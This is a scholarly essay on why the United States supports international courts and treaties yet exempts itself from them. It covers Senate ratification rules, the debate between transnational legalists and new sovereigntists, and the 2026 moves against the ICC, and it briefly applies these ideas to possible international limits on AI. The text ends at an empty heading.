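# American exemptionalism toward international courts and treaties

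## What exemptionalism means and how the United States joins treaties

The United States did more than any other country to create the system of international law and institutions that followed the Second World War, but it has often refused to submit to it. American governments promoted international criminal trials for half a century, from the Nuremberg tribunal to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. American diplomats also took part in the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, but the United States now imposes sanctions on the court's officials.

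Scholars use the term "exemptionalism" when a state supports international rules but exempts itself from them by staying out of a treaty, joining with reservations or not complying. The word plays on "American exceptionalism", the much older idea that the United States is fundamentally different from other nations. Much of the scholarship dates from the presidency of George W. Bush, but the ABA Journal (2026), a magazine for American lawyers, still describes the United States as supporting human rights standards and paying for their enforcement elsewhere while exempting itself at home.

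### Rival descriptions of the pattern

The usual starting point is Michael Ignatieff's introduction to *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights* (2005), which divides American conduct into exemptionalism, double standards and legal isolationism. He illustrates exemptionalism with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on liberties such as free speech. The United States ratified it but exempted itself from the ban on executing people for crimes they committed as juveniles. (The Supreme Court ended such executions in 2005.) The United States applies double standards when it criticizes other governments for ignoring reports by UN human rights bodies but rejects what the same bodies write about American prisons. Legal isolationism is American judges' habit of disregarding foreign precedents. Israeli judges read Canadian precedents and South African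 judges read German ones, whereas Justice Antonin Scalia dismissed a colleague's foreign examples as "inappropriate to the task of interpreting a constitution".

Ignatieff distinguishes exemptionalism from isolationism and from acting alone. For example, the Bush administration refused to have anything to do with the ICC but worked through the UN on HIV/AIDS. He thinks the United States complies with treaties about as well as other democracies do. He finds it unusual that a country that claims to lead the world on human rights also exempts itself from international rules.

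*Universal Exceptionalism in International Law* (2011), by Anu Bradford and Eric Posner, argues that all major powers approach international law in ways that suit their values and interests, and that scholars who single out the United States have usually treated the European view as universal without defending it. This is an objection to using "exceptional" to mean "worse than the rest". It is a weaker objection to Ignatieff's puzzle, which concerns a state that promotes rules and then exempts itself from them.

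Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who had run the State Department's human rights bureau under President Clinton, raised a different objection in *On American Exceptionalism* (2003). He complained that an earlier version of Ignatieff's list lumped unlike things together, and he proposed four "faces" instead, ordered from least to most blameworthy.

The mildest form is distinctive rights. American courts protect speech more strongly than European courts do, for instance against libel suits. Koh sees little harm in this because international law already tolerates some national variation. He is hardly more troubled by the American habit of using different labels, which he compares to measuring in feet and inches. When he defended the first American report to the UN Committee Against Torture, he had to explain why the United States kept no single set of statistics on torture. He answered that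 federal agencies and the fifty states did collect the figures, under headings such as "police brutality" and "cruel and unusual punishment".

Koh takes the name of his third face, the "flying buttress" mentality, from the legal scholar Louis Henkin. Soohoo (2008), in *Close to Home*, explains that the United States is more like a buttress than a pillar in the cathedral of human rights, because it supports the structure from outside and will not let the system examine American conduct. This doesn't worry Koh much either. He argues that many countries ratify human rights treaties and then ignore them, while the United States tends to comply without ratifying. The United States took nearly forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention after signing it, and nobody plausibly accused American officials of genocide in that time. In a shorter version of the article for The American Prospect, he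 calls non-ratification largely America's own loss, since the country gets little credit for rules it mostly follows.

Koh objects most to double standards. The United States held Taliban prisoners at Guantánamo Bay without the hearings that the Geneva Conventions provide for, but protested when others denied Geneva protections to captured Americans. He argues that such conduct weakens both the rules and the American claim to lead.

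In his 2005 list, Ignatieff treats double standards separately and credits Koh with identifying them as the most harmful kind. He still groups reservations, non-ratification and non-compliance together under exemptionalism. Koh's objection to this grouping is right, because following a rule without ratifying it is different from ratifying a rule and breaking it. Koh's leniency toward staying out of treaties makes sense for those that forbid an act, since a state can refrain from genocide whether or not it has joined the Genocide Convention. But it does not make sense for treaties that mainly set up a court or a team of inspectors, because a state that has not joined can hardly comply with a duty to let others judge it.

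The political scientist John Ruggie, in *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism, and Global Governance* (2005), describes two forms of exceptionalism that were present together from the start. Presidents drove the first, which built the post-war institutions. Franklin Roosevelt had to persuade a public with little taste for old-world power politics to stay engaged abroad, so he offered an international order that matched American ideals: free trade, collective security, human rights, and decolonization. The second form, centered in Congress, sought to keep those institutions from affecting domestic life, on the ground that the Constitution needed protection from outside interference.

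Ruggie finds both in the UN Charter of 1945. The American delegation added a reaffirmation of faith in human rights. It also needed the votes of southern Democratic senators, who wanted to keep racial segregation beyond international scrutiny, so it added Article 2.7, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. In 1954, a weakened version of the Bricker amendment to the Constitution fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. Under the original version, a treaty would have needed a law passed by both houses of Congress and the consent of every state legislature, in addition to the Senate's approval.

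This account makes the United States look less hypocritical, because the people who built the international order were often not the ones who sought exemption from it. The two groups were never entirely separate, and Ruggie thought the division between them was fading. He considered the Bush administration far more receptive to the exemptionalists than any before it.

### From negotiation to ratification

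The contest Ruggie describes between presidents and Congress takes place through a set of legal steps. In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements* that American lawyers use the term more narrowly, for an agreement that the Senate has approved and the president has ratified.

The president negotiates treaties, a power the Supreme Court now regards as the president's alone. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate chamber to consult about treaties with Native American nations in the South, and observers reported that he left vowing never to return in person for that purpose. Presidents soon stopped asking the Senate for advice during negotiations.

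The next step is signature, which for most modern treaties does not yet bind the state to the terms but does create an interim duty. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted by Kritsiotis in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, requires a signatory to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. How much this forbids is uncertain. *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (2019) points out that the article neither defines a breach nor settles what follows from one. A signatory can end this duty by making clear that it will not join the treaty, as the Bush administration did with the ICC's founding statute in 2002.

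In a letter in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), President Nixon urged senators to approve the convention. More than fifty years later, Mulligan still listed it as unratified. American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat most of it as law that binds everyone. Stephen Rademaker testified at a Senate hearing in 2016 that the Senate disagrees on important points.

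The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) shows how a treaty can sit in the Senate for so long. The president sends the treaty to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee may report it favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it may do nothing. Unlike bills, which die at the end of each two-year Congress, treaties stay before the committee until the Senate disposes of them or agrees to send them back to the president. A treaty can therefore remain unapproved for decades without any senator voting against it.

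If the committee reports the treaty, the full Senate may first amend the text, though the other countries must then agree to the change. The Senate next considers a "resolution of ratification", which gives its advice and consent. The resolution needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 are present. Amendments and reservations need only a simple majority, so a majority too small to approve a treaty can still set the terms for its approval.

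Those terms usually take the form of reservations, understandings and declarations. Mulligan distinguishes them by effect:

- A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty, and the other parties must accept it.
- An understanding records how the United States interprets a provision, without altering it.
- A declaration gives the Senate's position on an issue that the treaty raises.

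In practice, senators use these labels loosely, along with others such as "condition" and "proviso". The Senate qualified its approval of treaties as early as 1795, when it approved the Jay Treaty with Britain only after suspending an article that let Britain restrict American trade in the British West Indies. Britain ratified without objection.

The U.S. Senate's *Arthur Rynearson on Treaties* stresses that the Senate has no power to ratify treaties, although newspapers often report that it has done so. The Senate's consent allows the president to ratify, but the president may still decline. A president who ratifies must accept the Senate's conditions. Ratification is a formal act toward the other parties, in which the two governments exchange documents or, for a treaty with many members, the United States deposits its document with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

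### What binds at home, and what needs no Senate vote

Ratifying a treaty binds the United States under international law. The Constitution also makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but American courts will not enforce a non-self-executing treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Supreme Court treats a provision as non-self-executing when its text shows that intent or when the Senate made this a condition of its consent.

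*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows the effect. The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulate. President Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to follow the ruling. According to Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, the Supreme Court held that because the treaty was non-self-executing, the memorandum could not bind state courts unless Congress had authorized it.

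The United States still owed its duty to Mexico. A state that does not pass the laws needed to meet a treaty obligation is in breach, whatever its own courts hold. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes that this too puts the country in breach, which is why judges try hard to read the statute and the treaty as consistent. Non-self-execution is thus a milder exemption than a reservation, because it removes a means of enforcement but leaves the obligation in place.

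Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90% of the United States' international agreements are executive agreements rather than treaties, meaning the president makes them without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress authorizes some of them by ordinary legislation, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others rest on an earlier treaty, and a few rest on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive agreement, which revived an old argument, still not settled by any court, about whether agreements on some subjects must go to the Senate as treaties.

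All of these instruments are legally binding. Governments also sign political declarations, which are not legally binding, though breaking one can still damage a government's reputation.

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow generally and consistently because they believe the law requires it. These rules bind states without a signed treaty. The Supreme Court called customary international law "part of our law" in 1900, but scholars dispute how far that remains true in American courts.

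### Consent to be judged

A state can accept a rule and still refuse to let a court decide whether it has followed that rule. Under the principle of state consent, an international court may judge a state only if that state has agreed. A state can agree for a single dispute, through a treaty clause, or by a general declaration that accepts the International Court of Justice's "compulsory" jurisdiction in advance.

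The United States made such a declaration in 1946. When Nicaragua prepared to sue in 1984 over American support for armed rebels, the United States tried to narrow its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude the case. The court held the change ineffective and later ruled against the United States, as Koh recounts in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Former Yale Dean Harold Koh (Now Legal Adviser at the State Department)* (2012), which misprints the year as 1994. By the time of the judgment, the Reagan administration had withdrawn the general acceptance.

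The ICC raises a harder problem because it tries individuals. As Ruggie explains, it can prosecute a citizen of a state that never joined if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory and the suspect's own government has failed to act. American officials object that this subjects their citizens to a court their country never accepted. The court's defenders answer that the consent of the state where the crime happened is enough. Ignatieff writes that American negotiators in 1998 secured guarantees that their soldiers and politicians would never come before the court, but under this rule they had only safeguards.

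### The question about artificial intelligence

If one state led decisively in artificial intelligence, would it let outsiders limit how it uses the technology, or inspect its systems to check whether it complies?

The American treaty record is relevant here because the United States has held a commanding lead before, in 1945, and used it to write rules for all countries that included protections for itself. A binding agreement on AI would also need approval from the same Senate, unless it were made as an executive agreement. Other states would have little reason to trust a limit that nobody could check, and the United States has stubbornly resisted such checks. Ruggie recounts that senators made clear they would not accept international inspections under the biological weapons convention, and raised the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

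The inference could be wrong, because much of the writing on exemptionalism concerns human rights, where the United States had little to gain from letting others examine it. In nuclear arms control, the United States admitted Soviet and later Russian inspectors and sent its own in return.

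## Transnational legalists and new sovereigntists

American lawyers have argued since the 1990s over how often the United States should exempt itself from international rules. Transnational legalists want American courts and agencies to absorb international law into domestic law and practice. New sovereigntists see much of that law as a threat to constitutional self-government. Members of both groups have held foreign policy posts. Koh, the best-known legalist, was the State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013. John Bolton, a prominent sovereigntist, announced in 2002 as under secretary of state that the United States would not join the ICC.

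### How a rule becomes a habit

No world police force makes states obey international law, so Koh asks why they do. In a lecture, *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999), he recalls that on a sabbatical in England he saw everyone driving on the left. A single driver might do that by coincidence. Others might conform to the rule when it suits them, or comply with it to avoid fines and collisions. Koh reserves "obedience" for people who have made the rule part of their own values and would follow it even if nobody were watching. He thinks most domestic law works this way, since fear of the police is rarely why people don't litter.

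Koh uses the term "transnational legal process" for how states come to obey international law. The process begins with interaction, when a human rights group, a foreign government or a private citizen draws a state into a dispute before a body that can declare the law, such as a court, a legislature or a UN agency. The next step is interpretation, in which that body announces what the rule requires in the case. Internalization follows when domestic institutions write the interpretation into statutes, judgments or procedures. Officials then obey the rule as part of their own country's law.

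Koh's clearest example is torture. In 1980 a federal appeals court let Paraguayan victims sue a Paraguayan official in the United States under a little-known eighteenth-century statute. Other American courts followed, ruling that torture violated American law as well as international law. Congress drew on those rulings when it passed the Torture Victim Protection Act in the early 1990s. According to Koh, work on that law helped persuade skeptical officials in the first Bush administration to accept ratification of the UN Convention Against Torture, which the Senate had been slow to approve.

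Koh expects governments to correct many of their breaches because international rules become entangled with one another and with bureaucratic routine. Agencies employ lawyers to keep policy within the law, and they write procedures that assume compliance. Koh compares these routines to riverbeds that channel conduct. A government that departs from them runs into friction at home and abroad, and its own officials or interest groups may press it to change course.

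He gives a small example from 1992. The United States was returning Haitian refugees it intercepted on the high seas but giving a hearing to those who reached American waters. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and prepared to send its passengers back. A few years earlier, for unrelated reasons, the United States had extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve. When a Justice Department official learned of a 1988 legal opinion on the change, the Coast Guard consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore.

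The wider policy took longer to change. Koh and his students sued to stop the returns at sea, arguing that the United States had promised not to send refugees back to their persecutors. The Supreme Court rejected their argument in 1993. The UN refugee agency and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights condemned the policy, the Congressional Black Caucus campaigned against it, and the government changed course in late 1994. Koh claims only that practice moved closer to the law. He concedes that the process works sporadically, and that its failures in Cambodia, Bosnia and Rwanda are easier to see than its successes.

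### What double standards cost

The legalists also appeal to American interests. Koh defines sovereignty as a country's capacity to take part in international affairs. On that definition, a government that visibly follows shared rules gains sovereignty because others become more willing to work with it. Peter Spiro, then a law professor at Hofstra University, adds in *The New Sovereigntists* (Foreign Affairs, 2000) that a country outside a treaty usually gets no seat on the committees that interpret it. He compares the United States to someone who complains without having registered to vote.

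In The American Prospect, Koh uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to argue that double standards harm the United States. When American officials protested at Iraqi violations of the Geneva Conventions, much of the world had already judged the United States by its conduct at Guantánamo. The United States also failed to win the Security Council votes of close allies. The example is suggestive, but those allies objected to the war itself, and Koh does not separate the effect of the double standard from that of the policy.

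Koh's argument about international criminal courts is stronger because he points to specific benefits. He reasons that the United States is far more likely to appear before such courts as an accuser than as a defendant. The Yugoslav tribunal's indictments drove Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, two leading architects of the ethnic cleansing in Bosnia, out of political life before their arrest. He also credits the tribunal with sparing the United States from having to send troops to Belgrade to remove Slobodan Milošević.

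Koh made a similar case under oath in July 2026, when three ICC judges challenged American sanctions in a New York federal court. His *Expert Declaration of Harold Hongju Koh in Support of Plaintiffs* (2026) cites Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg. Jackson said the United States would not lay down a rule of criminal conduct for others that it would not accept against itself. Koh treats this as the principle behind eight decades of American support for international justice and argues that the sanctions break with it.

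### The sovereigntist case

Spiro, an opponent of the new sovereigntists, gave them their name. He distinguished them from isolationists because they were happy to join trade agreements and other arrangements that served American purposes, an approach he called "international law a la carte". His article is still a useful guide because it quotes them at length and sorts their arguments into claims about what international law contains, who makes it, and America's right to refuse it.

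The new sovereigntists first complain that much international law is vague and intrusive. Jack Goldsmith, then at the University of Chicago, noted that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans discrimination based on "status", and asked whether that word might one day include age, weight, beauty or intelligence. A government could agree to a harmless generality and later find it had accepted something specific and contentious. Sovereigntists add that older international law mostly left a state's treatment of its own citizens alone, while human rights treaties reach into matters that the Constitution reserves to the fifty states.

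Spiro answers that "due process" and "equal protection" were just as vague when Americans wrote them into the Constitution, and that the Supreme Court gave them content over time. He also argues that international law has long intruded on domestic affairs, since its limits on how governments treat foreigners affected domestic rules on property, inheritance and crime.

Sovereigntists also complain that nobody elects the people who make and apply these rules. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, warned that new forms of cooperation transfer rulemaking to organizations without American openness and accountability. Sovereigntists doubt, too, that the rules restrain those who most need restraint, since Iraq, Serbia and North Korea had all joined human rights treaties. In their view, a country that keeps its word then limits itself without limiting its enemies. Spiro accepts that international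 organizations have a real accountability problem, but he thinks member states usually control them closely. He sees no more reason to abandon a treaty because some states break it than to repeal the law against murder because some people kill.

Finally, sovereigntists hold that the United States may, and sometimes must, opt out of international rules. Yoo objected that the Chemical Weapons Convention let an international body choose officials whom the Constitution requires the executive branch to appoint. Robert Bork, a former federal judge, thought that the convention's inspections violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The United States ratified the convention anyway in 1997. Curtis Bradley of the University of Virginia argued that joining human rights treaties without conditions would intrude on the powers of the states. He and Goldsmith had argued in 1997 that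 federal courts should not enforce international norms such as established human rights.

Spiro thought that the new sovereigntists read the Constitution too rigidly, and that economics would settle the matter anyway. Consumers had boycotted French wine over France's nuclear tests in 1995, and he expected similar pressure on American companies. European firms had $38 billion invested in Texas, and some of their shareholders disliked the death penalty. He predicted that the states would soon give up the uses of the death penalty that most offended foreigners. The Supreme Court did end the execution of juvenile offenders, but not because states had been losing foreign factories.

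### Bolton, Rabkin, and Goldsmith and Posner

The sovereigntists agree on little beyond their suspicion of international authority. Bolton made the most political case against it. He saw a "globalist proposal" in nearly every area of public policy, and thought all of these proposals served to reduce the independence of nation-states, above all the United States. On this view, the merits of any one treaty matter less than the loss of independence to which they all contribute.

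Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell, gives the argument a constitutional basis. His book *Law without Nations?* (2005) contends that constitutional government depends on sovereign states. A constitution limits power because a particular people recognizes it as supreme and has institutions to enforce it. It is no longer supreme if its requirements can be revised by outside bodies, which are not backed by a people or bound by a constitution. Rabkin does not think the United States loses much by refusing such outside authority. In a passage Spiro quotes, he writes that "the United States can afford to safeguard its sovereignty" because other countries want access to American markets and will adapt to American preferences.

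*The Limits of International Law* (2005), by Goldsmith and Eric Posner, is mainly a theory of how states behave. It argues that states comply with international law only when compliance serves their interests, and that what looks like obedience to law usually fits one of four patterns:

- In a coincidence of interest, each state does what it would have done without any rule.
- In coordination, states gain from doing the same thing, as drivers gain from keeping to one side of the road.
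- In cooperation, each state holds back because it expects the other to retaliate if it does not.
- In coercion, a strong state makes a weaker one comply.

On this account, law can still be useful. For example, a treaty can make cooperation easier by spelling out what counts as cheating. But law has no independent influence on states, and a state will abandon a rule when its interests change.

If international law only records what states want to do, it is hard to see how it could endanger American self-government, as Bolton fears. Bradley and Goldsmith's argument about federal courts offers a way to reconcile the two views. The danger would then come from American judges and officials who apply international rules that no American legislature adopted, which is very close to what Koh recommends.

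### Rubio's restatement in 2026

Secretary of State Marco Rubio revived the sovereigntist case in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, announcing a campaign to dismantle the ICC. In *Why We're Dismantling the ICC*, Rubio (2026) first argues that the court has outgrown its original purpose. He writes that its supporters marketed it as a backstop for the gravest crimes and now want a world tribunal that can override American courts and the Constitution. His argument applies Goldsmith's warning about harmless generalities to an institution.

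On accountability, he objects that judges from "random countries" would try Americans under laws that Americans "neither consent to nor control". He cites the investigation of American forces in Afghanistan that the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, opened in 2020. He argues that she made herself the final judge of the American justice system by deciding that the United States had not prosecuted enough of its own soldiers. In a companion video reported in Jewish Insider's *Marco Rubio launches sweeping diplomatic offensive against ICC* (2026), he warned of "unelected globalist bureaucrats".

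To support his argument about consent, Rubio notes that President Clinton never sent the court's founding treaty to the Senate, and that in 2002 large majorities in Congress authorized the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans detained by the court. He predicts that the court will next target Border Patrol agents, Marines and federal prosecutors. He ends by citing the Declaration of Independence, which accused the British king of shipping colonists overseas for trial.

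Some of this is factually wrong. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser in George W. Bush's second term and himself a critic of the court, points out in *The ICC Has Real Flaws* (2026) that it has never claimed jurisdiction over what American police or Border Patrol agents do inside the United States. The court is not claiming new powers either. Just Security's *In Context* (2026), in which international lawyers annotate the article, notes that the court's jurisdiction over crimes on members' territory has been in the treaty from the start. Bensouda's successor set aside the American part of the Afghanistan investigation in 2021, and the court has charged no American.

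On consent, the annotators mainly reply that a state has always been able to punish crimes that foreigners commit on its soil, and that the ICC acts on behalf of states that have that power. If American consent were necessary, Russia could equally claim that Ukraine has no jurisdiction over Russian soldiers because Russians never agreed to it. Rubio himself co-sponsored a 2022 Senate resolution that praised the court and endorsed its jurisdiction over Russian crimes in Ukraine, although Russia is not a member either. Koh objects most to this double standard.

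Rubio has a stronger argument about who makes the final decision. The annotators offer reassurance that the court must defer when a country genuinely investigates its own people, but they also explain that ICC judges would decide whether an American investigation was genuine. A sovereigntist can accept their account of the procedure and still object to giving the judges that power. Bellinger, too, calls concern about soldiers serving abroad legitimate.

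Rubio also goes further than the writers Spiro described. Rabkin wanted the United States to stand aside and let other countries do as they liked, whereas Rubio wants to take the court away from the 125 countries that chose it. Hansler reports in *Rubio vows to ‘dismantle’ International Criminal Court* that American officials are urging members to leave. Rubio's defenders could answer that opting out does not work because the court can try Americans anyway. That would justify seeking an exemption for Americans, but not closing the court to countries that used their own sovereignty to join it.

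### Does ratification settle the question of consent?

Sovereigntists need to explain why a treaty that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote, and that Congress can still override, is less democratic than an ordinary law, which can pass with simple majorities.

The new sovereigntists' best answer is that senators approve a treaty's text, but other people later decide what it means. Spiro's comparison with the Constitution only partly addresses this. The Supreme Court also gave vague phrases their meaning, but presidents choose its justices, senators confirm them, and Americans can amend the Constitution without asking another country. They have no such control over a treaty committee in Geneva. In practice, the Senate can limit the committee's influence by making a treaty non-self-executing, so that American judges cannot enforce the committee's reading without legislation from Congress.

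The objection has more force against rules that enter American law without any vote on the treaty, which Koh's process allows. American judges treated the international ban on torture as enforceable more than a decade before the United States ratified the convention. Even so, the judges relied on a statute that Congress had passed, and Congress later gave democratic consent by endorsing their work in a new statute. Koh's theory would be easier to defend if it required such a vote, since a rule can also become established through executive practice and court rulings that voters barely notice.

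### Can anyone tell habit from interest?

Koh accepts that interest matters, writing that states come to obey out of "a perceived self-interest that becomes institutional habit". He objects that rational-choice theories treat every decision to comply as a fresh calculation, as though a driver weighed the merits of stopping at each red light. He therefore disagrees with Goldsmith and Posner mainly over what happens when a rule and a state's interest diverge. They expect the state to drop the rule, while he expects the habit of compliance to persist or return.

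The incident with the boat off Florida supports Koh's theory. The government wanted to send Haitians home and faced no foreign threat, but a legal opinion on a different subject changed what the Coast Guard did. Admitting one boatload was a small concession, though. The larger change in 1994 fits either theory, because by then the returns had become a political problem at home. Koh would say that campaigners used the law to create that problem, while Goldsmith and Posner could reply that the president changed course when his interests changed.

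Koh's theory is also hard to disprove, because it can treat compliance as evidence that a state has internalized a rule and noncompliance as a sign that internalization is possibly still under way. In his 1999 lecture, he reported an American commitment to sign the treaty banning landmines by 2006. The United States has not signed it, but the theory sets no deadline after which this would count against it.

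After the Bush administration renounced Clinton's signature of the ICC treaty, Koh predicted in The American Prospect that each act of cooperation with the court would undermine the renunciation. For almost twenty years he was largely right. In 2005 the Bush administration let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court. In 2010 Koh, by then Legal Adviser, declared on behalf of the United States that frustrating the treaty's purpose was "explicitly not the policy of this administration". Congress made it easier to assist the court after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But all this help was for cases against foreigners. President Trump imposed sanctions in 2020, after the prosecutor had sought to investigate Americans, and again in 2025 over cases involving the United States and Israel. Two decades of cooperation had not created a habit of letting the court judge Americans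 or their close allies, as a theory based on interest would predict.

The second Trump administration has also weakened the institutions on which Koh relies. Mohanty and Ranjan (2026), in *Trump 2.0*, accept Koh's view that resistance from officials inside the government blunted several of Trump's first-term policies, but they find that he is overcoming such resistance in his second term. Koh (2025), in *One Hundred Days of Lawlessness*, asks how robust the American guardrails are. A process that depends on government lawyers can also work in reverse if a president replaces them and their successors make defiance routine.

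Theories of interest also have a weakness, because almost any decision can look self-interested in hindsight. It is difficult to name the national interest that led the Supreme Court to end juvenile executions, an issue on which the United States had explicitly exempted itself from a treaty. Koh's theory describes lawsuits of this kind, and his declaration lists a brief in that case among the many he has filed. Hakimi and Cogan (2025) raise a different problem in *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, arguing that modern international law developed in close connection with American power and depended on it. If so, decades of American compliance reveal little about motives, because the rules rarely required much that the United States did not already want.

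The evidence supports each theory in a different kind of case. Habit and legal advice seem to govern routine matters that presidents care little about. When a president sees something important at stake, interests better explain the decision.

### What each school implies for AI

These arguments concern other subjects, but they also apply to limits on AI. A legalist would say that governments and campaigners could press for agreed standards without waiting for a treaty. American courts and agencies could adopt those standards, and government lawyers could build them into the rules for buying and using AI systems. The United States might then come to respect limits that it had never formally accepted. Koh's examples make this less promising, because they took years, more than a decade in the case of torture, and depended on victims or advocates who could see a violation and bring it before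 a court. Outsiders may never learn how a military or intelligence agency uses AI, in which case nobody can start the process.

Sovereigntists would object to a broad treaty with terms such as "safe" or "meaningful human control", particularly if an international body could later decide what those terms meant. Inspections would again raise Bork's objection about searches and Yoo's about who appoints the inspectors, and these objections might be stronger if the sites belonged to private companies. Sovereigntist reasoning would allow a narrow agreement with precise terms if the Senate approved it, American officials enforced it and the United States could leave it.

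Goldsmith and Posner's theory applies most directly to a dominant United States. In their account, a country accepts limits to obtain restraint from a rival that could otherwise hurt it. If the United States had a decisive lead in AI, a rival would have less restraint to offer, and Washington would have less reason to accept limits or inspectors in return. Koh would answer that even the strongest country faces problems it cannot solve alone, so it has to consider how partners will view it if it exempts itself. This argument gives a leading power a reason to accept limits only if it still needs those partners.

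## Explanations from American institutions and from power

Legalists and sovereigntists mostly argue about what the United States should do, while other scholars try to explain its behavior without praising or blaming it. Some point to domestic causes, namely the Senate and the conservative movement. Others point to American power and expect any dominant state to behave in much the same way.

### Moravcsik's four conditions

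The best-known domestic explanation comes from Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist then at Harvard. He wrote it for Ignatieff's 2005 book and summarized it in *Explaining the Paradox of American Human Rights Policy* (2003). He addresses Ignatieff's question of why the United States will not let anyone enforce international human rights norms at home.

Many writers attribute American exemptionalism to political culture, such as reverence for the Constitution, but Moravcsik finds little evidence for this. Many of the groups that oppose binding rulings on human rights favor them on trade, and American public opinion is closer to European opinion than people suppose. European governments, for example, abolished the death penalty in the 1970s and 1980s although nearly two-thirds of the public wanted to keep it, and a generation later about half of Italians still wanted it back. American support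 had fallen to 45% by the early 1970s, but criminal law belongs mostly to the states, so the federal government could not end executions nationwide as European governments did. The Supreme Court came close to doing so, then backed down when the most conservative states resisted.

Moravcsik instead points to American power, the stability of American democracy, a strong conservative minority and a divided system of government. A powerful country can promote human rights by itself, while countries like Denmark and Chile have to work through treaties. Stable democracies also gain less from human rights courts. New democracies have often supported such courts as insurance against a return to dictatorship, a risk that few Americans worried about. Moravcsik thinks power and stability leave much unexplained, since Britain and France join many treaties and still act alone when they choose, and most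 stable democracies have dropped their opposition to binding human rights treaties.

Moravcsik attributes the bitterness of the American debate to the conservative minority, which objects to what the treaties would require on issues such as race, labor and family life. Southern Democrats led this opposition in the 1950s, and Republican senators led it by 2003. He argues that the opponents feared American judges more than foreign ones. In the 1950s, spokesmen for the American Bar Association warned that if Congress refused to pass civil rights laws, minority groups could use the Genocide Convention to challenge state laws in court. Because the Senate, the states and the courts share power, this conservative minority has many chances to block a treaty or limit its effects.

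Moravcsik's main evidence is a table of the twelve most important human rights treaties since 1945. The Senate approved seven of them. He says Democrats held at least 55 seats each time, although they had that many in only half of the Senate's sessions since 1947. He is wrong about the Genocide Convention, which the Senate approved in February 1986, when Republicans held 53 seats. Democrats reached 55 only after the elections that November. The other six approvals fit his pattern, but four of them came between 1990 and 1994, so they are hardly independent tests.

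The United States is the only advanced democracy that meets all four conditions, which Moravcsik presents as the reason for its unusual conduct. This creates a deeper problem for the theory, because there is no second such country, so researchers cannot compare cases to learn which conditions matter most.

### The arithmetic of the Senate

Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, while nearly all other advanced democracies require less, usually a legislative majority. Every American state has two senators whatever its size, so 17 states can supply the 34 votes that block a treaty. In the 2020 census, the 17 least populous states, from Wyoming to Mississippi, had 24.6 million people, or 7.4% of the national total of 331.4 million. Their senators could defeat a treaty that every other senator supported.

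This figure is a minimum that a real vote is unlikely to match. The 17 states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Mississippi, and their senators seldom agree. If the 34 votes came from the 17 most populous states, they would represent 70% of Americans.

The two-thirds rule matters mainly because it makes treaties depend on votes from both parties. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so 34 senators from one party can block a treaty. Even with the 55 Democrats in Moravcsik's table, a treaty needed at least 12 Republican votes if every senator voted. The Foreign Relations Committee can also keep a treaty from reaching a floor vote, and Moravcsik notes that very conservative senators have usually chaired it since the Second World War.

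The Senate's two-thirds rule helps explain why the American record varies by subject. NAFTA went through Congress as an ordinary law, so a third of the Senate could not block it. But the rule stops a treaty only when a large enough minority of senators cares about defeating it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention won two-thirds of the Senate despite the sovereigntists' objections.

### Leaving without the Senate

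A president needs the Senate's consent to join a treaty but in practice can leave one without it. The Constitution contains no rule on withdrawal. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty.

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 31 UN entities and 35 bodies outside the UN. The withdrawal order followed a review by the Secretary of State, which Trump had ordered in February 2025. His memorandum, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), cites "the authority vested in me as President".

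The list includes the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992 and which is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. But many of the listed bodies impose few or no treaty obligations. The Sabin Center's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) also names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific research, and the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact. IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains that, for UN entities, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part or stops paying.

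Under these two procedures, supporters of a treaty need 67 senators to approve it, while opponents need to win only one presidential election to leave it. Lawyers have not settled whether a later president could rejoin the climate convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote. The ease of leaving does not explain why a president would want to leave, which theories about power address more directly.

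### Do all great powers do this?

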